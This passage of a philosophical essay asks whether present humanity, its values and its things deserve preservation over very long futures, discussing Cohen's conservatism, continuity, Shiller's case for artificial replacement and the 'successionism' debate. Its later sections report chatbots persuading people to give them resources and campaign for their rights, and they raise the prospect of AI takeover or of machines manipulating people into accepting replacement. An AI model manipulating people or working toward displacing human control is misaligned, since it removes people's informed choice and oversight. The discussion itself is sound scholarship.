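Long-run futures also involve large changes, and Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less conclusive for those. Suppose there is a single best level of intelligence, things get worse at the same rate on either side of it, and the present average is 100. A 2-point rise and a 2-point fall would both make things worse only if the best level lay between 99 and 101, which would be a coincidence. For 60-point changes, the range is 70 to 130, so someone can oppose both changes without believing that the present level is close to the best.

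Knowing that the present is not the best helps even less when many features change at once. Imagine each possible world as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and suppose that worlds are better the closer they are to the best one. Suppose also that civilization moves in a random direction, by half the distance between the present and the best world. If only one feature can vary, the move has a 50% chance of improving the world, because it leads either towards the best world or away from it. If 100 features can vary, the chance is only about 0.6%, because nearly every direction leads mostly sideways, which increases the distance from the best world. The present could therefore be far from the best and still be better than almost anything that an undirected process would produce. This gives people who care about the present a reason to worry about competition and drift,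 as long as those processes have no tendency to move towards what is valuable. This reasoning applies much less to futures that people choose, since they would not choose a direction at random.

The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If he is right, there may be no single ranking of all possible futures. Nebel suggests that we could still compare each future with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most. This makes the present a baseline without presuming in its favor, because any better future would still be preferable.

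We could also look for bias in judgments about whole futures by copying the neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, which doesn't require the options to lie on a scale. We would describe two futures in full and ask which is better, without presenting either as the current one. But everyone would recognize their own world. We could instead imagine people who have always lived in the other future and ask whether they would switch to ours. They would probably prefer to stay, but they would be judging by values they acquired in their own world, just as we judge by values we acquired in ours.

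Nebel considers a similar problem about a single life. Living as a great basketball player would require him to love philosophy less and have more athletic ambition. He is inclined to think that his actual attitudes can legitimately affect which life is better for him. If the same is true of civilizations, our preference for the present is not a mistake merely because we wouldn't have it if we had grown up somewhere else. But people in the other future could defend their own preference in the same way.

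## Do valuable things have a claim to be kept because they already exist?

Value conservatism is an attempt to explain why someone may have good reason to prefer the world she knows. Its main defender, the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen, describes it in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) as a bias in favor of keeping what is valuable.

One of Cohen's favorite examples was All Souls, his Oxford college. He thought it should refuse to become a different kind of institution, even to do more for research, if the change would destroy its identity. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that he wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly as it is. The college has put in plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls, but a modern glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be harder to accept.

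Cohen gives three grounds for the bias and discusses *particular value* the most. We can value a statue as the particular thing it is, and not only for its beauty. A person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly finer one treats the old statue as a container for beauty. Another ground is *personal value*, which comes from a thing's relation to someone. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that had no special merit, and a bride may keep her wedding dress when she could afford a better one.

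The remaining reason to keep valuable things that already exist is that we should accept some things as given. Cohen imagines a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls the scene "ghastly". Pugh and colleagues are not sure that the scene is ghastly.

### The size of the bias

Most of the later debate is about particular value. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) states Cohen's thesis as the claim that we have reason to preserve an existing thing that has final value, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Other considerations can outweigh this reason.

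In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) states the thesis as the requirement that a replacement be better than the existing thing by more than Δ, a bonus the existing thing gets for existing. This is the same condition that answered the reversal test.

For someone who wants to maximize value, Δ is zero. She will accept any improvement, however small, and won't care which of two equally good things she has. Cohen would turn down small improvements, and he would think the loss of the old thing regrettable even when he accepted a large one. He admitted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to keep valuable things.

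Cohen declined to say how large Δ should be. In a draft of the paper, he wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) replies that how much one value weighs against another is surely a philosophical question too. The weight matters for long-run futures because some of them might be vastly better than the present, and Cohen's reason for keeping what exists can't settle whether to turn those down unless we know how strong it is.

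Cohen's reason for keeping existing valuable things does help defenders of the status quo in one way. Bader notes that it can require us to act to save such things, as well as not to destroy them. If a cathedral is crumbling, we have reason to repair it. So it is no objection to Cohen that the status quo needs upkeep.

### Why injustice gets no protection

The thesis covers only valuable things, so it gives nobody a reason to keep slavery or a caste system. Cohen also held that justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. This matters when something valuable depends on an injustice. For example, if a court's music and ceremonies depend on the labor of serfs, the serfs should go free even if the music and ceremonies end.

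Cohen believed that a just society would remove the effects of brute luck on how well people's lives go. Pugh and colleagues argue that, because inborn talent is a matter of luck, justice might call for genetic enhancement of people born with fewer talents, and that by Cohen's own rule this would override any reason to leave human nature alone.

Asked whether he would use genetic manipulation to get rid of envy, Cohen answered that he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish. A defender of an unjust society could likewise say that its hierarchies help make it the particular society he cherishes. Cohen can reject this argument only because he ranks justice above conservation, so someone who accepts his conservatism without that ranking can't reject it in the same way.

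Bader asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing gives us an extra reason to keep what is good, it might equally give us an extra reason to get rid of what is bad. We could then approve a series of changes that each make the world worse. Suppose an existing evil has a value of −10 and counts as 3 points worse because it exists, for a total of −13. Replacing it with an evil of −12 would seem like an improvement. But once the new evil exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with an evil of −14 would seem like an improvement too. A conservative can avoid this by giving existing evils no extra weight, but she then has to explain why existing goods should get extra weight.

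### Does caring about a thing mean refusing to exchange it?

Nebel calls Cohen's view *existential conservatism*. He agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doubts that this makes exchanging them wrong. Suppose you pick up a stranger's $10 bill, and one of your own flies out of your pocket and lands in the stranger's hands. Nobody has anything to regret, and Cohen could say this is because money is only a means. But suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses, which you value for its own sake, and you lose it while getting another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that you have more to regret than you did with the money.

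Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, makes a similar point with an example adapted from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A painter loves making particular paintings and doesn't care how much artistic value the world contains. She might destroy one of her own works to make another that she knows will be less good, so she is neither a maximizer nor a conservative.

Nebel also thinks that existential conservatism protects the wrong things. Sandcastles and chalk drawings can be valuable, but we have no reason to make them last forever. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody should keep it when a more pleasant one is available. The most awkward cases for this view involve restoration. Suppose All Souls has just admitted undergraduates, started hosting children's birthday parties and become a Christian rock label, and that we could undo these changes.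 Cohen would surely want to. But if the new college has any final value, existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep it and no reason to restore the old one.

Scheffler's own view, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, handles these cases better. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves seeing reasons to preserve it, and that if the thing deserves to be valued, we really have those reasons. People who loved the old All Souls are still attached to it, and nobody has had time to grow attached to the record label. But the view ties our reasons too closely to our tastes. Nebel doesn't value opera, and he still thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily prevent that. We also seem to have reason to save a great ecosystem that nobody appreciates, or a distant planet that nobody has seen.

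Nebel's alternative is *object-affecting conservatism*. On this view, if something is worth caring about for its own sake, which he calls having status-value, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, lasting is good for it. People are the clearest examples of such things. Survival would also be good for the Nazi Party, but we have no reason to preserve the party because it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

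An existing person can be better off if she lives longer. But many philosophers think that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. If they are right, a possible replacement loses nothing if we never create it, so the existing thing has a claim that the replacement lacks. Nebel extends this reasoning to ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, though he doesn't insist on the extension. If only sentient beings can be better or worse off, the reasoning protects people and animals but gives no direct protection to a language or a constitution.

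### Attachment and history

Quigley thinks that Nebel's test of restoration is too easy. The new All Souls is worse than the old one, so anybody would want the old one back. The hard case is a replacement that is just as good as the original. Quigley doesn't see how object-affecting conservatism can favor the original in that case, since the replacement also has status-value. He also doubts that ordinary people share Nebel's concern for remote planets, given how many of them are content to eat factory-farmed pigs.

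He bases the reason to conserve on attachment instead. We put time and attention into the things around us, we come to rely on them, and losing them hurts. The pain explains why people want a lost thing back and why that wish fades as they get used to its replacement. It also explains Cohen's loyalty to his eraser. People can even be attached to something that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be disrespectful to build her a different and slightly better one.

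Psychology alone wouldn't show that people should stay this way, since they might be better off learning not to get attached. Quigley's answer draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. A person who is always looking for improvements, whether in her marriage or her furniture, will probably be less content than one who accepts much of what she has. The pain of a broken attachment counts morally even when justice requires the break, as in Quigley's example of people who built their lives around suburban housing before it became clear that such housing harms the climate and the poor. All this fits with maximizing value, because the pain can be subtracted from the total.

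But over long periods that loss becomes small. Quigley suggests that a moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is. Suppose a town's old meeting hall gives it 10 units of value a year, which familiarity raises to 12. A new hall would give 11 at first, and 13.2 once it became familiar after 25 years. If the town replaces the old hall, it loses 1 unit a year for 25 years, then gains 1.2 a year, and makes up the loss after about 46 years. Attachment is a good reason to spare the people who love the old hall, but a poor reason to prefer that hall when planning for the next thousand years, because people will become attached to whatever they grow up with.

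A thing's history may give it a more durable claim to be kept. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, can accept many of Cohen's verdicts by counting historical significance as one thing that makes an object valuable for its own sake. Michelangelo's *David* would then be worth more than a better-carved statue finished yesterday, so a consequentialist who maximizes value would keep it.

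An example from Pugh and colleagues supports this. They imagine that Michelangelo has just finished a sculpture of Eve when he thinks of an even better one, which he can make only by destroying *Eve* and reusing the material. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to justify than destroying *David*. Both sculptures exist, so if existence were what mattered, the two cases should seem more alike.

Sass allows that we may have stronger reason to preserve historic things than their value alone would suggest. A conservative could explain this as respect for a heritage or as part of a virtuous connection with it. A claim based on history can also grow stronger with time. The Pyramids have outlived the civilization that built them, and Sass thinks most people would regard their destruction as a great tragedy. If today's buildings and institutions survive for 4,000 years, people then may have more reason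 to keep them than we do now.

Some philosophers defend conserving valuable things without giving them extra weight for already existing. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain first-order properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. A cathedral's workmanship might be one such property. The paper claims to avoid status quo bias, whereas other accounts try to justify it. The claim is plausible, because a cathedral's workmanship doesn't depend on our being used to it. But the same reasoning gives the present no advantage just for being the present. A future full of things with the right properties would have an equally strong claim to be conserved once it arrived.

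*Conservatism Reconsidered* (O'Brien 2021) argues that Cohen's examples don't settle whether existence itself matters, because standard views about value can explain them. It offers a cleaner test using two "mirrored histories" in which time has no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Neither history contains more of the thing, but only the first contains a loss. Anyone who prefers the second history has some support for Cohen's thesis.

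Quigley accepts that some people will have this preference but doubts that it can explain everyday conservatism. Cohen said that everyone sane has some conservative bias, but a person who was indifferent between the two histories wouldn't seem insane. The case also has little bearing on real civilizations, which have both a beginning and an end. For example, a language spoken from the year 1000 to 3000 and one spoken from 3000 to 5000 both eventually die out.

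### What lasts long enough to be conserved?

Cohen and his critics mostly write about colleges, works of art and living people. Their accounts protect less over a period of 10,000 years, because much of what they cover will not last that long. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, unless medicine changes greatly, and most of the objects they own will be gone too. A claim to be kept can last for thousands of years only if it belongs to something longer-lived, such as a language, an institution or the human species.

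Pugh and colleagues face this problem when they apply Cohen's view to human enhancement. Cohen's view has an advantage over most objections to redesigning human beings because it doesn't require our nature to be special. If we had evolved differently, it would favor keeping that nature instead. But only particular people exist now. Future people have no existing nature to conserve, so the argument applies to them only if humanity itself counts as an existing thing. In a later paper, *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* (2016), Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu conclude that Cohen's conservatism isn't enough on its own and add a reasonable partiality for humanity.

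Even if languages, institutions and species are things we can conserve, they survive by changing. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the features it inherits and replaces the rest, which would be very conservative by today's standards. At 25 years to a generation, 10,000 years is 400 generations. Since 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.018, less than 2% of today's features would remain.

How a conservative should judge the result depends on what makes something the same thing over time. If an unbroken line of descent is enough, humanity would have conserved itself, but so would almost any civilization that changed slowly, including one that competition had shaped into something nobody wanted. If the features matter, humanity would have lost nearly all of what it set out to keep without anyone making a large mistake. Cohen distinguishes what All Souls is from how it is, but he meant this distinction for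 a college whose members know roughly which changes would ruin it, and it is much harder to apply to a species.

Pugh and colleagues think no conservative should regret changes such as the rise in average IQ scores over the past few generations or the long decline in violence. They think such changes respect existing value the way the college's plumbing did. Most people would agree about violence, but we are judging its decline by the values it left us with. A warrior aristocrat of a thousand years ago might have seen it as the end of something he cherished.

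Keeping one long-lived thing may also mean changing another. Pugh and colleagues describe a man who takes a drug that stops him ageing and adds 30 years to his life. They argue that he is conserving something valuable, much like a builder who replaces worn stone. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher starts from Cohen's view and argues that biomedical enhancement may be essential to maintain our current values. If he is right, a conservative may have to choose between human values and the human body as it is now.

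### Whose things?

Bader points out that Cohen's conservative bias covers future things as well as present ones, as long as they will exist whatever we decide. Few things in the distant future meet this condition, because different choices now lead to different people, who will build different cities and write different books.

In most choices about the distant future, then, present things will be gone whatever we choose, and we decide what replaces them. Bader's discussion of such cases suggests that Cohen can say little about them. Suppose x will disappear whatever we do, and we can decide whether y or z replaces it. Whether y or z exists depends on our choice, so neither gets the bonus, and giving the bonus to x won't save it. Even if y closely resembles x, the bias for existing things gives us no reason to choose y. People who want the world of the year 12,000 to resemble ours need to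 show that the resemblance is valuable.

Later generations will also have existing things of their own. To put numbers on an example of Bader's, suppose the present arrangement is worth 10, two possible replacements are worth 12 and 14, and whatever exists always gets a bonus of 3. People should move to the 14, which beats the present by more than the bonus, but not to the 12. If they wrongly move to the 12, they should then stay there, because the 14 is now only 2 points better than what they have. A civilization that had gone through a second-rate transformation would therefore have a conservative reason to keep the outcome, including whatever its founders got wrong.

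The reason to conserve thus seems to belong to whoever is alive, and it is a reason to keep the valuable things they have, rather than what people had in the early twenty-first century. Foragers could have cited it against the first farmers, and if the foragers had prevailed, All Souls, which Cohen defends, would never have existed.

The fact that something valuable already exists can still give us a reason to keep it. A mother's reason to save her own child is no weaker because other mothers have the same reason to save theirs. Similarly, we may have good reason to refuse to trade existing people, languages and institutions for slightly better ones, and our descendants may have equally good reason to refuse to trade theirs. But someone who ranks whole futures from no particular place in time can't use this reason to put ours first, since people in each of the other futures could give the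 same reason for favoring theirs.

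## Does continuity with present humanity matter in the far future?

Nearly everything people love today will be gone in 10,000 years. Anyone who wants the world of that time to still be ours in some sense needs a reason that doesn't depend on keeping particular things. Continuity, meaning the links between a future and the people alive now, might supply one. People may value different links. A grandmother may not mind that her family will one day speak a different language, as long as it is still her family, while someone with no children may only want somebody to go on reading Homer.

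They care about different links. A future can be continuous with the present in at least four ways:

- There is continuity of *descent* if its inhabitants are our children's children, and so on.
- There is continuity of *memory and culture* if they know where they came from and still use some of our stories, languages and discoveries.
- There is continuity of *values* if they care about what we care about.
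- There is continuity of *consent* if the people who lived through each change accepted it.

Suppose that people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children over the next three centuries. They are happy and enjoy the company of the intelligent machines they have built. After the last human dies, the machines go on arguing about Plato and looking after one another. Our culture and values survive in this future, and people accepted each step towards it, but nobody in it is our biological descendant. Now suppose that a war burns every library, and the survivors' descendants found a slave empire and have never heard of us. They are our biological descendants, but they have inherited nothing else from us. Someone who says that continuity matters has to say which of these futures has more of what she cares about.

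### Surviving and staying the same

The philosopher Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value because human beings can reason, respond to moral demands, make art and do science. He thinks the right response to something with that kind of value is to keep it in existence. Many people think extinction would be bad because it would prevent billions of happy lives, but Frick doubts that we have reason to create people just because they would be happy. His argument gives us a reason to make sure that there are people, but not that there are many of them or that they live as we do, so a few million people with none of our customs would be enough.

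In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of us would lose heart. A cancer researcher would see little point in work that might take decades to help anyone, and even ordinary pleasures might seem hollow. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on there being people after us.

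The kind of successors a person needs depends on their project. A mathematician needs successors who do mathematics, and these might be machines. A cancer researcher needs successors who can get cancer, and someone who has kept up a family farm may need grandchildren.

The argument also seems to require only a few centuries of successors, since hardly anyone who learns that the Sun will one day make Earth uninhabitable gives up their work. But each later generation will need successors of its own. The philosopher Agnes Callard finds this disturbing, and says in *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, that it makes humanity look like a pyramid scheme. The returns in such a scheme come from people who join later, and the last to join lose out.

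Bernard Williams defends a preference for human beings more directly in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters, and that among human beings "she's human" is already a reason to help someone. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they managed us, or even removed us. He thinks the question then is which side we are on. The journalist Sigal Samuel similarly argues in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us."

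Others see this preference for humanity as mere favoritism. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that putting human values ahead of those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would grant AIs some control of the future even if they didn't share his values, as he would with human children. Williams could agree that the preference isn't impartial and still deny that this is a fault. But racists also ask which side we are on, so loyalty needs a limit. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation about AI between Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which Aaronson suggests that the limit might lie between wanting your own group to dominate, which is hard to defend, and wanting it to continue to exist, which most people would accept.

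Wanting a group to continue doesn't settle how much it may change. Williams's loyalty is to human beings, but he leaves open whether people in the year 12,000 with redesigned bodies and minds would still be on our side.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we should not try to keep humanity going at all. His argument, as Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, presents it, has roughly these steps:

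1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if that changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
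4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would produce better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of people.
5. Humanity could die out at little cost to anyone alive, if each generation had fewer children or one generation had none.
6. So once we can make such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children.

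Shiller defends premise 3 by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves richer if future generations would lose far more than we gain, for instance by warming the climate. A different climate policy would have led to different people being born, so the policy that warms the climate must be wrong because it leads to worse lives than another would have. The same is true when we decline to bring about a much better future. Shiller also warns, much as MacAskill and Mogensen do, that we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

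One might reply that making the future worse than it was going to be is worse than declining to make it better. Shiller answers in a footnote that this distinction makes sense only if history has a course that doesn't depend on what we do. When everything depends on our choice, he sees no obvious way to say what that course was. His answer is close to the persistence argument, since it gives humanity's continuation no special protection as the default. It is less convincing for the next few generations, because people will keep having children for a long time unless someone acts to prevent it.

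Shiller also answers people who think our flaws give life depth. He argues that if some imperfection is good for a creature, we could design new creatures with exactly the right amount, and it would be remarkable luck if human beings already had it. Other people would rather fix our flaws than replace us. Shiller replies that repairing an old design is harder than starting again, and that even perfect humans would need farmland and living space.

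Someone who values continuity can question premise 5. If Scheffler is right, people who knew they were among the last might lose much of what gives their lives a point, which is a large harm. Shiller expects them to have the company of each other and of their "artificial progeny". That company might be enough for the mathematician, but not for the farmer who wanted grandchildren.

She can also say that humanity is irreplaceable. Shiller says this is one natural way to reject his argument, but the only irreplaceable feature he can think of is that we are natural, and he finds it arbitrary to treat that as a chief virtue. Frick's view offers a better candidate, which is humanity itself. Cohen would similarly keep a particular statue even if he could replace it with a slightly finer one. But she has to say how this value adds up over time. Suppose each artificial generation would be better off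 than a human one by 3 units. If the end of humanity is a single loss of 300 units, replacement makes up for it after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. If humanity's existence is instead worth 5 units in every generation, replacement loses 2 units each generation and never makes up for the loss.

Even then, her argument is only against extinction. Shiller suggests we could keep a token number of people in small communities. A million people would need about one eight-thousandth of what 8 billion use now, and humanity would survive. Anyone who objects to that future must want more than survival, perhaps for people to run their own affairs or to have a world that is mostly theirs.

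### Would our own descendants be any closer to us?

Hanson defends artificial successors without claiming that they would live better than we do. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future AIs will be our descendants, and that people are wrong to think of them as invaders from another world. His blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* compares two stories. In one, values keep changing as they always have, until powerful descendants who don't share ours come into conflict with us. In the other, a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. Hanson thinks the stories differ mainly in what the successors are made of, how fast things change, and whether obsolete humans are likely to keep their property.

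If we condemn artificial successors because they would be very different from us, we must also condemn our own distant descendants, who will be very different too. Hardly anyone wants to prevent those descendants from existing, so being different is not enough to condemn a successor. Hanson adds that people usually compare the strangest AI they can imagine with today's humans, when they should compare it with humans of the same distant date.

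The argument works against people who object only to successors being different from us, but people who care about descent or consent object to how the successors came to replace us. *Why I am not a successionist* illustrates this with two histories of chimps. In one, they evolve into us. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Both histories end with a better animal in charge, but the chimps' line continues only in the first. The second history also lacks consent, however, because the llamas sterilize the chimps without asking. If the chimps had brought up the llamas as their own and then chosen not to breed, only descent would be missing, and many people would find the story sad rather than wrong.

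Hanson would also say that AIs are more like adopted children than llamas. In Lantz's paraphrase, he expects companies to give AIs many human values because such products will sell, and AIs to continue our old arguments, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle.

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that this is enough. In her conversation with Hanson, she suggests that human values have changed on the surface while a core, such as enjoying one's experiences, has stayed much the same. She imagines a process that has no experiences and only makes a number in a ledger go up, and is fairly sure that such a world would lack whatever she cares about. Hanson answers that customers would pay perhaps 5% more for assistants with real experiences. Grace thinks some people might prefer assistants without experiences.

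Hanson's harder question for Grace is how abstractly we should describe our values. A music lover might accept losing a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, losing hip hop as long as there is music, and losing music as long as people enjoy something as complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Our values have already changed many times if we describe them narrowly, and almost any clever successor would share them if we describe them broadly enough. Grace replies that we have a reason to preserve whatever we value. This helps only once she has decided how abstractly to describe her values. She may not need to decide exactly, because a world without any experience would lack what people care about under nearly every description.

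We could also accept Hanson's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. If our biological descendants would become as alien to us as a machine that cares only about its ledger, that may be a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about machines.

Hanson also argues from evolution that it makes sense to favor groups that carry our genes or ideas into the future, such as our families. Favoring people who stay on Earth over people who leave for space doesn't help our genes, since all human genes are on Earth now, and he thinks favoring biological minds over artificial ones is a similar mistake. Aaronson rightly objects that evolution doesn't determine which loyalties he ought to have. Natural selection would also favor a man who secretly fathered a thousand children, but few people would say this gives men a reason to do so.

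### A chain of small changes

Aaronson cares most about how fast change happens. He thinks people don't mind if each generation changes by 1%, even when the changes eventually add up to something very different. A sudden takeover is more alarming, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaces them.

Suppose we can place values on a scale, and each generation moves one unit from its parents. Everyone can live with a world up to five units from their own values and would hate anything further away. Parents will then always accept their children's world, but the founders would accept a later generation's world only if the net change since their own time is five units or less.

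| How each generation changes | Typical distance from the founders after 25 generations | After 400 generations (10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, always in the same direction | 25 | 400 |
| One unit, in either direction at random | 5 | 20 |
| One unit at random, after first returning a tenth of the way to the founders' values | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If each generation's values shift in the same direction, the founders would hate the world of the sixth generation, only 150 years later. If the shifts are random, values typically take 25 generations to reach the limit of what the founders could accept. With a steady pull back towards the founders' values, their descendants would nearly always stay within that limit.

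Much of the disagreement between Grace and Hanson is about whether anything keeps future human values close to present ones. Grace suspects that human biology does, and that an AI could have any values. Hanson thinks anthropology shows how much human values can vary. He told Aaronson that people who fear AI but not their own descendants must believe that something keeps humans within bounds but would not do the same for machines. That belief could well be true, since every human generation has grown up in bodies with much the same needs.

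Even in a chain with no pull, each generation accepts what the next one does. Someone might say that this acceptance justifies the result, because the alternative is to give one generation a veto over all the others. Hanson argues that we would probably be worse off if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers must be like. Aaronson sees a similar chain in his own life. He shares almost no interests with his two-year-old self, but he identifies with that child through all the selves in between.

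A two-year-old and the adult she becomes are the same person, but successive generations are different people. A man who takes out 400 small loans has agreed to the whole debt, because he signed for every loan. When 400 generations each accept a small change, nobody has agreed to the total. The first generation accepted only the first change, and the last accepted only the final one, starting from a position it didn't choose.

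Acceptance can also mean very little. Hanson thinks people mostly go along with changes in the world around them. If going along counts as consent, nearly every change in history had consent, including the spread of slavery, which people who were not enslaved went along with. Even full consent would show only that people were free to choose. We might still be horrified by a world that a generation made with complete control of its affairs, or love one that it drifted into without any control.

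We could skip the intermediate generations and ask what the founders would think of the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, another of Hanson's conversation partners, believes that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and approve of much of it, including, on reflection, the end of slavery. Aaronson guesses that Plato might need a decade to come round. But living somewhere for a decade changes people whether or not the place deserves their approval. If a visitor from today would come to accept slavery after ten years in ancient Athens, Plato's eventual approval of our world would be no evidence that we are right. The test is more convincing if Plato changes his mind for reasons he can explain, and if the visitor still rejects slavery after hearing the Athenians' reasons for it.

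### The dispute over successionism

In 2025 and 2026 these questions entered a public dispute about *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a June 2025 report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. Samuel attended a later symposium in New York in September 2025 and met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

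As Vox reports it, Faggella's argument starts from the value of consciousness, which his opponents also accept. He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that now carries the flame. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asks why we should insist on the old torch. But we may be able to create such AI without humanity coming to an end. The argument gives us a reason to create new conscious beings if we can, but it needs something like Shiller's premise about limited resources to give us a reason to disappear.

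A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. He was relying only on cultural continuity. Others at the event hoped to merge with machines, and one biologist expected only a select group to survive. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the word "successionism" obscures views like these. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by a separate AI but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided they are transformed versions of ourselves. People who transformed in this way would keep a personal link to the future that most of humanity might not share.

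It is hard to say how many people hold such views. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks they are few but very influential. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this as approval of our replacement. Musk's post doesn't mention what should happen to humans afterwards.

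Other people expect AI to take control but don't think it deserves to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other, and that he feared everyone's death more. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* summarizes a related argument that unmodified humans can't compete, so the only choice is between strange transhumans and strange AI. Even if these forecasts about competition are correct, they don't make the outcome good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good.

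In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain the appeal of successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. People are saddened by the prospect of becoming obsolete and dread catastrophe. Centuries of progress have taught them to expect new technology to improve their lives, and they don't like to be on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all these tensions at once, so Kulveit expects it to spread whether or not it is true.

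One commenter replied that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about the AI safety movement. That seems fair, since people who warn of disaster also get to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit acknowledges that he is explaining why the idea spreads, but he also gives some arguments against it in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the mild claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treating it as support for whatever succession we will get if nobody prevents it. He would rather humanity became much wiser before deciding. He also thinks that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity are force and trickery.

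The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that humanity should stay human. He judges a future by whether its inhabitants could still appreciate Shakespeare. If they couldn't, parents, lovers and rivals must have changed so much that the plays no longer had anything to do with them. People who lived for centuries and settled the galaxy could still pass this test. A single mind that had absorbed everyone would fail, and so would machines without consciousness, even if they could discuss *King Lear* well. Hoel takes the possibility of such machines seriously because he thinks something can be intelligent without being conscious.

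Hoel argues that we can't make moral judgments about a future that is too strange. For example, we don't know what murder would mean to a mind that could copy itself without limit. But if we can't judge such futures, we can't condemn them either, as Hoel does when he calls them horrors. He would do better to say that we shouldn't aim for a future when we can't tell whether it would be worth having. He also holds that being human has a moral worth beyond happiness, which is why *Brave New World* disturbs us although its characters are content. He accepts the drawback of this view, that a human future will probably still contain racism and war.

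Shakespeare may also be a weaker link than Hoel supposes. In the mid-twentieth century, the anthropologist Laura Bohannan told the story of *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in Nigeria. They enjoyed it but thought Claudius had done well to marry his brother's widow. People with very different values can enjoy the same story, and a conscious machine trained on human writing might pass Hoel's test more easily than some of our own descendants.

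Kulveit's objection about force and trickery doesn't depend on what the successors are like, but it would no longer apply if people changed their minds about being replaced. In fifty years, someone might sincerely prefer leaving the world to a machine she had known all her life to having children. Shiller's proposal would then have the consent it needs. But Kulveit points out that chatbots have already persuaded some people to give them resources and campaign for their rights, and the chatbots haven't necessarily learned much about morality. People might accept every step towards their own replacement only because the machines had become so good at persuading them.

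## Do risk and irreversibility justify a presumption against change?

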